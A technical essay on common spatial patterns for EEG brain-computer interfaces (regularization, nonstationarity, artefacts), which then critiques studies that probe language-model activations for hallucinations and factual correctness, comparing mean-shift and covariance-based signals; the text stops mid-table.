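In *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009) proved that such a threshold exists. Below a critical strength that depends only on the number of dimensions and the two sample sizes, a signal can't be reliably detected from the sample eigenvalues. In the notation used here, the critical ratio is (1 + h)/(1 − c₂), the square root of the interval's upper end. A true ratio of 9 is easy to detect with two samples per dimension, though its sample value would be about 22. Detecting a true ratio of 1.25 takes about 41 samples per dimension, or over 160,000 independent activations per class for a language model with 4,000 dimensions.

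EEG recordings can be closer to the first row than they look. In a public competition dataset, one person was recorded with 118 electrodes and had 28 training trials, or 14 per class if they were split evenly. By the 2BT rule, a two-second trial with most of its power in a 4 Hz band contains about 16 independent samples. That gives about 224 independent samples per class, or 1.9 per dimension.

### Shrinkage, penalties and other people's data

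Lotte and Guan (2011), in *Regularizing Common Spatial Patterns to Improve BCI Designs*, divide the repairs for overfitting into two families. One changes the covariance estimates before CSP uses them. Shrinkage replaces each class's matrix Σ with

(1 − γ)Σ + γI,

where I is the identity matrix and γ lies between 0 and 1. The other family leaves the matrices alone and adds a penalty to the denominator of the ratio:

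wᵀΣ_A w / (wᵀΣ_B w + α wᵀKw).

The matrix K determines which directions the penalty discourages. With K = I, the method is Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes large weights. To find the directions that suit class B, the researcher has to solve a second problem with the classes swapped, because some of the smallest eigenvalues of the first problem now belong to directions with a large penalty.

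For example, a real direction might have variances of 9 in class A and 1 in class B, while a noise direction has sample variances of 1 and, by chance, 0.086. The ratios are 9 and 11.6, so CSP ranks the noise direction higher. Adding 0.5 to both denominators changes the ratios to 6 and 1.7, and shrinkage with γ = 0.2 changes them to 7.4 and 3.7, so either repair ranks the real direction first. Both repairs raise denominators that are too small by chance and have much less effect on the rest. Unlike plain CSP, they also depend on the units of measurement.

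The penalty can also use knowledge about the brain. Lotte and Guan's weighted version penalizes an electrode heavily if it had little weight in other people's CSP directions. Their spatial version penalizes differences between the weights of neighbouring electrodes. It has no obvious counterpart for activations, because their coordinates have no neighbours. When Lotte and Guan tested the spatial penalty on 14 people in *Spatially Regularized Common Spatial Patterns for EEG Classification* (2010), it raised accuracy by around 10% for those with poor CSP results.

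The 2011 comparison tested ten regularized variants and plain CSP on data from 17 people in three competition datasets. The recordings had 22, 60 or 118 electrodes, and the training sets ranged from 28 to 224 trials. Every method used an 8–30 Hz filter, a two-second window, six directions and a Fisher discriminant. The researchers chose the amount of regularization for each person by tenfold cross-validation on the training trials, except in one variant that sets it by a formula.

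Eight of the ten variants beat CSP on average. The two best, weighted and plain Tikhonov regularization, raised mean accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points and median accuracy by almost 10. The median of 17 scores is one person's score, so the mean gain is a better guide to what a user could expect. Only plain Tikhonov's advantage over CSP was statistically significant. Mainly people with poor initial results improved, including the person with 28 training trials, while accuracy hardly changed for those who already did well.

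Shrinkage did less well than the penalties. Setting γ by the standard Ledoit–Wolf formula didn't improve on CSP, although in an earlier study by Lotte and Guan it had clearly beaten CSP when there was very little training data. The formula is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, which Lotte and Guan suggest is harder than finding a good direction and not quite the right goal. Combining shrinkage with a penalty didn't help either.

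A few people did worse with regularization than without it, even though cross-validation could have set the regularization to zero or close to it. Lotte and Guan suspect that the EEG changed between the training and test trials, so performance on held-out training trials did not predict test performance well.

In *Spatial Filtering for Brain Computer Interfaces*, He and Wu (2018) randomly split each of 16 people's trials in half thirty times and found that Tikhonov regularization generally improved accuracy. It also slightly lowered the variance ratios that CSP maximizes, as one would expect if part of those ratios was noise. But in *Subject-independent Classification of Meditative State from the Resting State using EEG* (2025), plain CSP did as well as the regularized version in every frequency band and classification setting. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the penalty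 suppresses large weights, which may be the useful ones.

Shrinkage can pull a new user's covariance matrix toward a generic matrix built from earlier users' data instead of toward the identity matrix. The resulting estimate is a weighted average of the two. Some versions give more weight to earlier users with more trials, others to those whose EEG resembles the new user's. Among these methods, Lotte and Guan got the best results by first searching for a subset of earlier users whose data classified the new user's training trials well.

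Samek, Kawanabe and Müller (2013), in *Divergence-based Framework for Common Spatial Patterns Algorithms*, computed the directions entirely from other people's data and used the new user's own trials only to train the final classifier. Their data came from 80 people who had never used a brain-computer interface, with 75 calibration trials per class. The borrowed directions clearly beat CSP when CSP had fewer than 15 trials per class, and matched it when CSP had all 75.

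Samek, Meinecke and Müller (2012), in *Transferring Subspaces Between Subjects in Brain-Computer Interfacing*, warn that borrowing from another person whose signals differ can skew the directions and reduce accuracy.

### How a good direction goes bad

Even a perfectly estimated covariance matrix describes only the period in which the data were recorded. *Invariant Common Spatial Patterns* (Blankertz, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2007) notes that calibration usually lasts 10 to 30 minutes in a monotonous setting, so it can't include all the conditions that occur in use.

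The brain and the equipment both change. Blythe, Meinecke and colleagues (2018) note in *Explorative Data Analysis for Changes in Neural Activity* that as people tire during a session, their alpha activity (about 7–15 Hz) rises during every kind of imagery. Alpha over the visual cortex also rises and falls with attention and with how much there is to look at. Electrode gel dries and caps slip. In their review *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Cecotti, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe how sleep and stress alter the signal between days.

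The start of live feedback is especially difficult. During calibration the user follows cues and sees no result. Once feedback starts, she has to watch a cursor and may try a different mental strategy when it goes the wrong way. Blankertz and colleagues measured how this can change the EEG by giving people fake feedback. They told participants to find out how to control a cursor, but it followed a preprogrammed sequence, with runs of increasing success to provoke satisfaction and runs at chance level to provoke annoyance. Alpha power over central and parietal areas was lower during the fake feedback than during calibration.

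A small error in a direction can make the classifier fail completely after such a change. In the earlier two-electrode example, the direction (1, −1) cancels the visual rhythm exactly. If estimation error turns it into (1, −0.8), one fifth of the visual rhythm remains in the score. The rhythm has variance 25, so this adds 0.2² × 25 = 1 to the score's variance, which becomes 5 in class A and 2 in class B. The classifier still works with a cut-off of √10 ≈ 3.2, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

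Then the user gets tired and the visual rhythm doubles in amplitude. Its variance rises to 100 and the leak rises to 4, so the score's variance becomes 8 in class A and 5 in class B. Both are now above the cut-off, so the classifier assigns nearly every trial to class A. The ratio of the two variances also falls from 2.5 to 1.6, so the classes would be harder to separate even with a new cut-off.

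### Invariant CSP and stationary CSP

Blankertz and colleagues' repair was to measure the disturbance in advance and penalize any direction that picks it up. Let Ξ be the covariance matrix of the disturbance. Invariant CSP maximizes

wᵀΣ_A w / wᵀ[(1 − ξ)(Σ_A + Σ_B) + ξΞ]w,

and then solves the same problem with Σ_B on top. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between separating the classes and ignoring the disturbance. At ξ = 0 the method is ordinary CSP. To estimate Ξ for the visual alpha rhythm, the researchers asked people to keep their eyes open for about 40 seconds and closed for about 20, since closing the eyes makes this rhythm much stronger.

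In a first test, they added alpha activity extracted from a separate eyes-closed recording to motor-imagery data. The table gives the classification errors as they scaled up the added activity, with ξ fixed at 0.5.

| Amount of alpha added | CSP error | Invariant CSP error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 37.9% | 11.4% |

CSP's error barely rose until the disturbance was large, and then it tripled. The two methods' directions looked almost the same on the scalp, but the invariant method's had an extra spot of opposite sign behind the right motor cortex, which subtracted activity from the back of the head. This is the same kind of correction as changing −0.8 back to −1 in the two-electrode example.

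The researchers added the same disturbance they had prepared for, so the test shows that the method works when Ξ is right. Their second test used real changes in four people. They trained on a session with cues from a moving shape and tested on a session with letter cues at the centre of the screen, which demanded less visual processing. Errors fell overall, but cross-validation selected ξ = 0 for one person, which gave them ordinary CSP. For another, any ξ above 0.5 would have given very poor results in the letter session, and cross-validation on the training session greatly underestimated how poor they would be.

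The main limitation is that the disturbance must be known beforehand. Stationary CSP avoids this by detecting changes within the calibration data. Wojcikiewicz, Vidaurre and Kawanabe presented it at a conference in *Stationary Common Spatial Patterns* (2011), and Samek and colleagues developed it in *Stationary common spatial patterns for brain-computer interfacing* (2012).

The method divides each class's trials into K consecutive chunks and compares each chunk's covariance matrix Σ⁽ᵏ⁾ with the class average Σ. The differences cancel if one simply averages them, since some chunks lie above the average and others below. So the method first computes the eigenvalues of each difference and flips the negative ones to positive, an operation written P:

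Δ = (1/K) Σₖ P(Σ⁽ᵏ⁾ − Σ),

where the sum runs over the chunks. A direction along which the variance keeps changing, up or down, has a large wᵀΔw. Stationary CSP maximizes

wᵀΣ_A w / wᵀ[Σ_A + Σ_B + λ(Δ_A + Δ_B)]w

and again repeats the calculation with the classes swapped. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not an eigenvalue.

Wojcikiewicz and colleagues tested stationary CSP on 80 novices, training it on a calibration session and testing it on 300 trials with feedback. It had significantly lower errors overall (p = 0.007). The improvement was concentrated in people with an error above 30%, who can hardly control the system (p = 0.007). The group between 15% and 30% showed no sign of improvement (p = 0.66), and the improvement in the group below 15% fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

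Sorting people by their results can exaggerate a pattern like this, because some people have a high CSP error partly through bad luck in the estimated directions, and almost any other method would look better on them. The same caution applies to Lotte and Guan's poor performers, but not to the overall comparison, which included everyone.

The strength of the penalty, λ, greatly affects the error. Subject 20 had an error of 39.3% with CSP. Stationary CSP reduced it to 28% at λ = 0.1 and 19.3% at λ = 0.5, but the error rose to 37.7% at λ = 2.5 and 42.7% at λ = 10. Cross-validation picked λ = 0.5 for this subject.

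Flipping negative eigenvalues can also hide which directions are stable. Samek, Kawanabe and Müller give an example with two trials in which two channels keep the same variances, but their covariance is 0.05 in one trial and 0.25 in the other, with an average of 0.15. The score's variance is stable along either channel but not along mixtures of the two. Each difference matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 0.1 or −0.1 off it, so its eigenvalues are 0.1 and −0.1. Flipping the negative one gives 0.1 times the identity matrix, which penalizes every direction equally. The method therefore becomes Tikhonov regularization and no longer favours the stable directions.

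Samek and colleagues replaced the flip with a divergence, which measures how much each trial's distribution along w differs from the class average. On their 80 people, a version that finds the directions one at a time improved on CSP, but the improvement was only just significant (p = 0.048). A version that finds all the directions together showed no improvement.

They also tested a two-step alternative that removes the least stable directions from the data and then runs CSP on what remains. For one user this cut the error from 40% to 18%. For another it raised the error from 9.3% to 18.3%, because the unstable activity it removed came from the motor cortex and included the signal. The strength of the mu rhythm varies from trial to trial even when the user follows the cue exactly. A method that deletes directions without using the labels may discard one that is informative but somewhat unstable,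 which a soft penalty can keep.

Stability doesn't prevent overfitting, either. Dong, Komosar and colleagues (2023), in *Scatter-based common spatial patterns*, point out that stationary CSP cannot handle non-invertible covariance matrices. If the signal has zero variance along w in every trial, the variance never changes, so the penalty is also zero. One remedy they describe puts the stationary and Tikhonov penalties in the same denominator, which adds a second penalty strength to tune.

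### Adapting during use

No fixed direction works after every change, so another approach is to keep updating the system while the person uses it. In the two-electrode example, the simplest update keeps the direction and moves the cut-off to the running average of the log variance. After the visual rhythm doubles, the cut-off moves from 3.2 to √40 = 6.3, which again lies between the two classes. This update works without labels only if the user imagines both movements about equally often. If she imagines only the left hand for several minutes, the average drifts toward that class, and the update starts to remove the signal that distinguishes the two movements.

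Moving the cut-off also leaves the ratio at 1.6. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues make this distinction by measuring both the error rate and the area over the ROC curve, which is 1 minus the AUROC. A shift that affects both classes equally is easy to correct, but separability lost to a poor direction is much harder to recover. Stationary CSP improved both measures, so its advantage did not come only from a better-placed cut-off.

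Cecotti and colleagues' review describes more ambitious methods. Some give extra weight to calibration trials that resemble the current data. Others align the distribution of new data with that of the old data before classification, or retrain the classifier as data arrive. A change detector can also monitor the covariance matrices and correct for an abrupt shift. The review attributes much of the loss in accuracy to covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes but the probability of each class given the input, P(Y|X), does not.

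In the example, that description fits the two electrodes together, since subtracting one from the other recovers the mu rhythm however strong the visual rhythm is. But it doesn't fit the score along (1, −0.8), where a variance of 5 indicated class A before the change and class B after it. Reweighting old trials by how closely their scores resemble the new ones would make classification worse, because the old trials with a variance near 5 have the wrong label for the new data. A researcher who adapts only the last stage of the pipeline can't assume that P(Y|X) is stable there just because it was stable in the raw recording.

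Blankertz and colleagues argued in 2007 that adaptation may also be too slow to follow quick fluctuations, and noted that online adaptive systems had until then used only four to nine channels. They saw adaptation as a complement to invariant directions and proposed updating Ξ from incoming data, which requires no labels.

Data from earlier sessions can also help, since a long-term user would like to record only a few new calibration trials each day. In *A Transfer Learning Algorithm to Reduce Brain-Computer Interface Calibration Time*, a method that reuses earlier data worked best for most of the stroke patients tested, but for some patients the standard algorithm did much better in a couple of sessions. The method has a setting that should have prevented this. The paper attributes the failure to tuning that setting by leave-one-out cross-validation, which overfits when there are only a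 few new trials.

Tikhonov regularization and invariant CSP had the same difficulty. Someone must choose the strength of each repair, and the calibration data are either too few or too unlike the later data to choose it well. Cecotti and colleagues list the lack of a standard evaluation protocol among the open problems, which also makes it hard to tell which adaptive method is best. Many systems still need frequent recalibration.

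### When one bad trial captures a direction

EEG artefacts are signals that don't come from the brain, such as those from blinks, muscles or loose electrodes. They are often far stronger than the mu rhythm. CSP averages the covariance matrices of all trials in a class, so a single extreme trial can dominate the average. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* explains that an artefact gets a high eigenvalue if it is unevenly distributed between the classes. Blinks that occur equally often in both classes mostly cancel out of the ratio, but an even split is unlikely with few trials.

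Suppose each class has 75 trials and one electrode has variance 1 in all of them, except for a single class-A trial in which it comes loose and its amplitude is 20 times larger, so its variance is 400. Its average variance in class A is then (74 + 400)/75 = 6.3, which gives a variance ratio of 6.3 between the classes. The real mu rhythm in the two-electrode example had a ratio of only 4, so CSP ranks the loose electrode first. But the electrode's score is the same in 74 of the 75 class-A trials as in class B, so it is nearly useless for classification.

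This happened with subject 20, whose error fell from 39.3% to 19.3% with stationary CSP. One of the two directions CSP chose was centred on a single electrode, which had a clear outlier in trial 15. With the stationary penalty, the direction moved to the motor cortex. A loose electrode makes one chunk of trials very different from the average, so penalizing change over time can reduce its influence.

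The robust methods that Samek and colleagues review mostly work by limiting the influence of extreme trials on the covariance estimates:

- Trial pruning discards suspicious trials before computing the average.
- M-estimators keep every trial or sample but give less weight to those far from the rest.
- Methods based on L_p norms replace the squares in the variance with a lower power. With absolute values, the loose electrode contributes 20 instead of 400, and the ratio falls from 6.3 to 94/75 = 1.25.
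- Models based on Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, treat extreme values as less surprising and so adjust less to fit them.
- Maxmin methods look for the direction that does best under the least favourable covariance matrix in a plausible range.

A simpler protection is to divide each trial's covariance matrix by its trace, the sum of the variances at all electrodes, so every trial has the same total. With 62 electrodes of equal variance, the loose electrode accounts for 1/62 of the total in a normal trial and 87% in the bad one. Its ratio after averaging is 1.7, down from 6.3 but still well above 1.

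Samek and colleagues also divided covariance matrices by their traces, but in the recording of subject 74, the first direction still focused on one electrode with a strong artefact. They compared three versions of their penalty on unstable directions, which differ in a parameter β that sets how much extreme trials count. With β = 0, where the penalty is based on the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, the error was 45.9%, close to chance. A positive β, which reduces the influence of extreme trials, gave 34.9%, and a negative β, which increases it, gave 13.8%.

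Giving an artefact more influence reduced the error here because β applied to the penalty, which can steer the direction away from a bad trial only if that trial affects it. This differs from robust covariance estimation, where the bad trial should have little effect on the estimate. When Samek and colleagues used the same family of divergences to combine data from many people, positive values of β worked better because the aim was to ignore people unlike the rest.

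The researchers also repaired the same recording using other people's data, by penalizing directions whose scores were distributed differently from other users' scores. Subject 74 improved more than anyone else. Nobody else had an artefact at that electrode, so the penalty removed it. Across all 80 people, this method beat CSP (p < 0.0001), the strongest statistical result among their comparisons with plain CSP on a full calibration session. However, the researchers deliberately kept bad trials and electrodes, so ordinary data cleaning might have achieved some of the same gains.

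Robust estimators don't correct for an artefact that appears in every trial. Samek and colleagues describe a calibration session in which an arrow shows the user which hand to imagine moving. The user may unintentionally move her eyes slightly in the arrow's direction. These movements produce a signal that differs reliably between left and right trials, so CSP can build a direction on it. No trial is an outlier, the variance ratio is stable over the session, and cross-validation on the calibration data gives high accuracy. The direction fails in a later session without the arrow, when the eyes stay still.

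## Hallucination detection and the claim that the signal is a mean shift

CSP suits EEG because imagined movements change the signal's variance and leave its mean at zero. In a language model, two classes of activations can differ in mean, spread or both, so a covariance contrast is useful only if the spread adds information. Lee and colleagues concluded that spread adds almost nothing to the detection of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, because a single difference in means dominates the signal. Much of their evidence is sound, but one of their central experiments would have given the same result on any dataset.

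### Linear probes on ready-made answers

Lee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). These datasets supply the factual and hallucinated answers, so the models read the text instead of writing it. They used the last token's activation from whichever layer worked best, trained each probe on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

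| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Mean difference plus four further directions | 0.891 |
| Fisher discriminant with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic probe, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic probe, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic probe, L2 penalty, after whitening | 0.790 |
| Linear probe after removing the mean-difference direction | 0.499 |
| Linear probe after subtracting each class's own mean | 0.503 |

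The L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, matters here because each TruthfulQA probe had only about 3,300 training examples for roughly 4,000 dimensions.

Lee and colleagues label the mean difference "Fisher" in their tables, so their "Fisher LDA gap" is the penalized logistic probe's score minus the mean difference's score, 0.952 − 0.834 = 0.118. The Fisher discriminant with shrinkage closes 0.086 of this gap, or 73%. They infer that most of the gap comes from the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix, and little from nonlinear structure. But both classifiers being compared are linear, so the gap can't measure nonlinear structure. The 73% measures how much the noise correction improves on the plain mean difference. In the four-coordinate example, which has no second signal, the same correction raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.93.

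The four further directions come from what remains after removing the mean difference, so the two classes have equal averages along them. They probably still help because a linear probe can use them to cancel noise, just as electrode 2 was useful in the two-electrode example although the mu rhythm never reached it.

Whitening made the penalized probe much worse. A probe normally needs large weights to use a direction in which the activations hardly vary, and the penalty discourages large weights. Whitening stretches these directions until they vary as much as the others, so the penalty no longer discourages the probe from using them. With so few examples, many of these directions contain mostly noise. With other data, whitening can help by reducing the influence of an irrelevant feature with high variance.

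### Why the collapse to chance was guaranteed

Lee and colleagues removed the mean difference by projecting it out. With δ as the unit vector along Δμ, each activation h becomes

h − δ(δᵀh).

This subtracts Δμ from the difference between the class means, so the means become equal. The AUROC of linear probes then fell to 0.499. The researchers took this as confirmation that the mean shift is necessary for detection.

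For a linear probe, it is necessary on every dataset. The first half of the reason is the theorem from *LEACE* about equal means, which says that no linear predictor then beats a constant one on any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse for cross-entropy, the loss that logistic probes minimize. Suppose a fraction π of the examples are positive, and start from the constant predictor that always outputs π. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

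π·E[h] − E[yh] = −π(1 − π)Δμ,

where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for the rest. If Δμ is not zero, a small step along Δμ lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant. A linear predictor can therefore improve on a constant exactly when the class means differ.

We can't infer anything about the covariances from the collapse. In the four-coordinate example, projecting out the mean difference leaves coordinate 2 unchanged. A linear probe would score 0.50 on what remains, but the squared score along coordinate 2 would still reach 0.80.

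He and colleagues make a similar point about privacy audits, in which a data owner erases a sensitive attribute and then checks that a linear probe performs at chance. The probe has to fail on the data used for the erasure, so its failure there is no evidence that the erasure works on new data. Lee and colleagues tested on held-out examples, but they trained their probe on data with equal means, for which the best linear probe is a constant.

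Two groups can also have equal means across a whole dataset even when a linear probe can tell them apart within subsets of it. In one experiment, He and colleagues tried to erase whether a chest X-ray shows a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After erasure, X-rays with and without a tube had equal means overall, but linear probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same could happen with a hallucination signal if the mean shift pointed in opposite directions for two kinds of question.

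LEACE itself is a gentler way of equalizing means than projection. For two classes it replaces h with

h − Δμ · (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ),

where μ is the overall mean and Σ the overall covariance matrix. The numerator is the Fisher score, since Σ⁻¹Δμ and the Fisher discriminant differ only in length. LEACE therefore reads each activation along the Fisher discriminant and subtracts a matching multiple of the mean difference. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine map equalizes the means with a smaller average squared change to the activations. Like projection, it leaves differences in spread almost entirely in place.

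### The evidence about covariance

Lee and colleagues also compared methods that target variance. Contrastive PCA with five directions scored 0.699 on TruthfulQA, averaged over the three models, the lowest of the seven subspace methods. Ordinary PCA directions scored 0.795. CovFisher, a related method that uses the top 20 eigenvectors of the difference between the two class covariance matrices, averaged 0.834 over all nine combinations. Lee and colleagues conclude that methods targeting the mean beat those targeting variance.

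However, CovFisher passes its 20 projections to a logistic regression. By the same theorem, a logistic regression can use only the mean difference that happens to lie within those 20 directions, not the difference in variance that selected them. Contrastive PCA has the same limitation if its projections also went to a linear classifier, as those of the other subspace methods did wherever the paper specifies the classifier. To test for variance, the researchers would have needed to square the projections first, as the CSP pipeline does before its final classifier. A score of 0.834 with a linear classifier isn't evidence of a variance signal either, because 100 randomly chosen coordinates scored 0.840.

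Lee and colleagues support the claim that the covariances match by comparing the eigenvalues of the two class covariance matrices on TruthfulQA. The correlation between the two lists of the 20 largest eigenvalues was 0.964, 0.980 and 0.982 in the three models. This is weak evidence, because steeply falling lists tend to correlate strongly even when their values differ. For example, the lists 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/20 and 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, 1/400 have a correlation of 0.96, although their last entries differ by a factor of 20.

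Even if the eigenvalues were identical, the covariances could differ, because eigenvalues don't specify the directions of the variance. Suppose class A has variances 9 and 1 along two independent coordinates, class B has variances 1 and 9, and all means are zero. Both covariances have eigenvalues 9 and 1, but CSP would find variance ratios of 9 and 1/9, and the score x₁² − x₂² would separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.90.

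The best evidence against a useful variance signal comes from a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which could in principle have learned such a signal. Its AUROC was within 0.002 of the penalized logistic probe's in all nine combinations. This is a good reason to use the simpler probe when building a detector for these datasets.

The network received the original activations, though, with the mean difference still present, and a strong linear signal leaves little room for improvement. If the scores are roughly Gaussian and independent, the squares of their d′ values add. A variance signal with an AUROC of 0.80 on its own would raise 0.952 to about 0.97, an increase the experiment should have shown if the network could learn the signal. A variance signal with an AUROC of 0.60 would add only 0.002. The paper reports no nonlinear or quadratic probe on the mean-centred activations, where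 even a weak variance signal would be easier to detect.

### Nonlinear probes after the means are equal

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran this kind of experiment for three other concepts: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a short biography, and whether a response is safe. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and used 7,200 training examples per concept. They applied LEACE, trained a small neural network on the result and measured its accuracy on held-out examples. They then repeated the test after also removing the two eigenvectors of Σ₊ − Σ₋ with the largest absolute eigenvalues, where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. These are contrastive PCA directions with r = 1.

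| Concept | Majority-class accuracy | After LEACE | After also removing two covariance directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.560 | 0.693 | 0.563 |
| Gender | 0.539 | 0.743 | 0.687 |
| Safety | 0.510 | 0.732 | 0.625 |

With equal means, the network still beat the majority class by about 19 percentage points on average. Removing two more directions cut this margin to about 9. The most striking case was sycophancy in Mistral-7B, where accuracy fell from 0.920 after LEACE to 0.551, the majority rate. A linear probe would have detected no sycophancy signal after LEACE.

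Some of the low scores probably reflect failed training. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the network scored exactly the majority rate after LEACE and 0.606 after the researchers removed two more directions. Removing information can't make a concept easier to detect, so the first network must have missed a signal. The researchers also didn't test whether removing two arbitrary high-variance directions might have disrupted the network too. Still, accuracy on related control tasks changed by less than two points on average, so the removal did not simply destroy the activations.

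These results show that probes can perform at chance after mean removal even when there is a strong variance signal, but they don't show that hallucinations have such a signal. They also make Lee and colleagues' neural network result somewhat more convincing, because a small network detected strong nonlinear signals with a similar number of examples.

LEACE would be a safer way to repeat the experiment for hallucinations than subtracting each class's own mean. Subtracting class means changes each class differently, and a nonlinear probe might detect the change itself. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes this problem in a quadratic version of LEACE that also equalizes the covariances. That version transforms each class differently, so a sufficiently powerful network can use traces of the transformation to recover the label. A variant avoids this by applying the same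 projection to every example, but it removes only some of the quadratic information.

### A million examples and a different label

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used far more data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions from three models with two to three billion parameters, and marked an answer correct if it approximately matched the reference. Then they appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and took the activation at that word. The probe had to predict whether the appended word was right, so correct answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False" were positive examples, and the other two combinations were negative.

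This gave 643,000 training examples for Gemma-2-2b and 1.22 million each for Llama-3.2-3b and Qwen-2.5-3b, which is between 280 and 600 examples per dimension. The table shows the AUROC on new trivia questions.

| Probe | Gemma-2-2b | Llama-3.2-3b | Qwen-2.5-3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant, 20,000 examples | – | 0.557 | 0.599 |
| Fisher discriminant, all examples | 0.711 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
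| Fisher discriminant, all examples, tuned shrinkage | 0.712 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| Small neural network | 0.759 | 0.687 | 0.732 |

The neural network beat the Fisher discriminant by 0.05 to 0.10, and a poor covariance estimate is unlikely to explain its lead. The Ledoit–Wolf formula set shrinkage to less than 0.0001, which made almost no difference. The example counts overstate how much independent data there was, since each question supplied many answers and each answer appeared twice. But heavier shrinkage didn't help much either when the researchers tuned the amount on separate questions.

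Sample size explains part of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, whose probes had about 0.8 to 4.5 training examples per dimension. With so little data, there is a lot of estimation error for shrinkage to correct. Bhandari and colleagues came closer to that ratio with subsamples of 20,000 (6.5 and 9.8 examples per dimension), which lowered the Fisher discriminant's AUROC by 0.054 and 0.033. The correlations between dimensions were still essential with the full training sets. Increasing shrinkage until the covariance matrix was diagonal lowered validation AUROC from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65. The two studies also measure different gaps, since Lee and colleagues' 73% comes from comparing linear classifiers with each other, while Bhandari and colleagues compare linear classifiers with nonlinear ones.

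The labels may matter even more. Let c be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be +1 for "True" and −1 for "False". Suppose the activation simply adds the two pieces of information,

h = cu + tv + noise,

where u and v are orthogonal unit vectors. Correctness is then a plain mean shift along u. But the probe has to predict whether c and t agree. Among the examples where they agree, half have c = t = +1 and half have c = t = −1, so the average of h is zero. Where they disagree, the average is also zero. The two classes have equal means, and every linear probe fails.

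The covariances do differ, because the labelling turns a difference in means into a difference in covariance. Along (u + v)/√2, the two terms reinforce each other when c and t agree and cancel when they disagree. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the score's variance is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. CSP would find this direction, and a neural network could learn to multiply the two signals.

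Linear probes did better than chance, so the models must have computed some of the agreement themselves by the time they read the appended word. The network's extra accuracy could come from a richer representation of correctness, or from combining correctness with the appended word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. A simple check would be to train one logistic probe on the "True" examples and another on the "False" examples. If the pair matched the network's accuracy, a nonlinear representation of correctness would not be needed to explain the network's advantage.

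The same possibility weakens the scheme's protection against shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues balanced the four combinations so that a feature of the answer alone, such as its length, couldn't predict the label. This prevents a linear probe from exploiting such a feature when the activation adds the two pieces of information. But if wrong answers tend to be longer, a network can learn that a long answer followed by "False" is probably a positive example.

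Differences in wording may also have made Lee and colleagues' task easier. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to detect hallucinations with a simple comparison of word frequencies, without access to the model. This reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval question-answering pairs and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, but only about 0.50 on two datasets of freely generated answers. Consistent differences in wording could shift the average activation, and a linear probe would detect that shift whether or not the model represented the answer as false.

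Lee and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Answer length alone scored at most 0.61. In Qwen2.5-7B, moving activations along the mean difference changed accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions by 0.058 between the two ends of the range, and ten random directions had no consistent effect. The mean-difference directions from different datasets were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.12, while those from two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category, had a cosine of 0.85. Lee and colleagues suggest that each dataset contains a different type of hallucination. But the answers in both halves of TruthfulQA were written through the same process, so a shortcut in the wording would produce the same pattern.

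Their direction also failed on model-generated text. In a test with 817 TruthfulQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe scored 0.943 on the ready-made answers, but the mean difference from those answers scored 0.477 on the generated ones. The mean differences for the two kinds of text had a cosine of −0.095. A monitor has to work on generated text, so the result for ready-made answers is a poor guide to how it would perform.

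Bhandari and colleagues' probes transferred better, though between datasets of generated answers. Without retraining, the network scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on HaluEval questions and between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. It beat all the linear probes in five of the six tests. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the plain mean difference scored 0.672 and the network 0.573. In that test, about 16% of Qwen's sampled responses asked for clarification, and the automatic matching counted them as wrong.

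### Testing the covariance matrices directly

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested for a difference in covariance without training a probe, in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* They compared three pairs of text classes: computer science and Shakespeare, information security and the theory of computation, and hateful and non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election. Each class had 100 sentences. The researchers averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence's tokens, in GPT-OSS-20B and the older model BERT-large, and reduced the result to 50 dimensions with PCA. They then computed

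F = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / ½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₂‖),

where ‖Σ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Identical matrices give 0. Two matrices of equal norm give at most √2, or 1.41, when they have no directions of variation in common.

Sampling noise makes F positive even when the true covariances are equal. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the class labels 1,000 times and recalculated F each time. The p-value is roughly the fraction of shuffles with an F at least as large as the F from the original labels.

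| Pair | F in GPT-OSS-20B | F in BERT-large |
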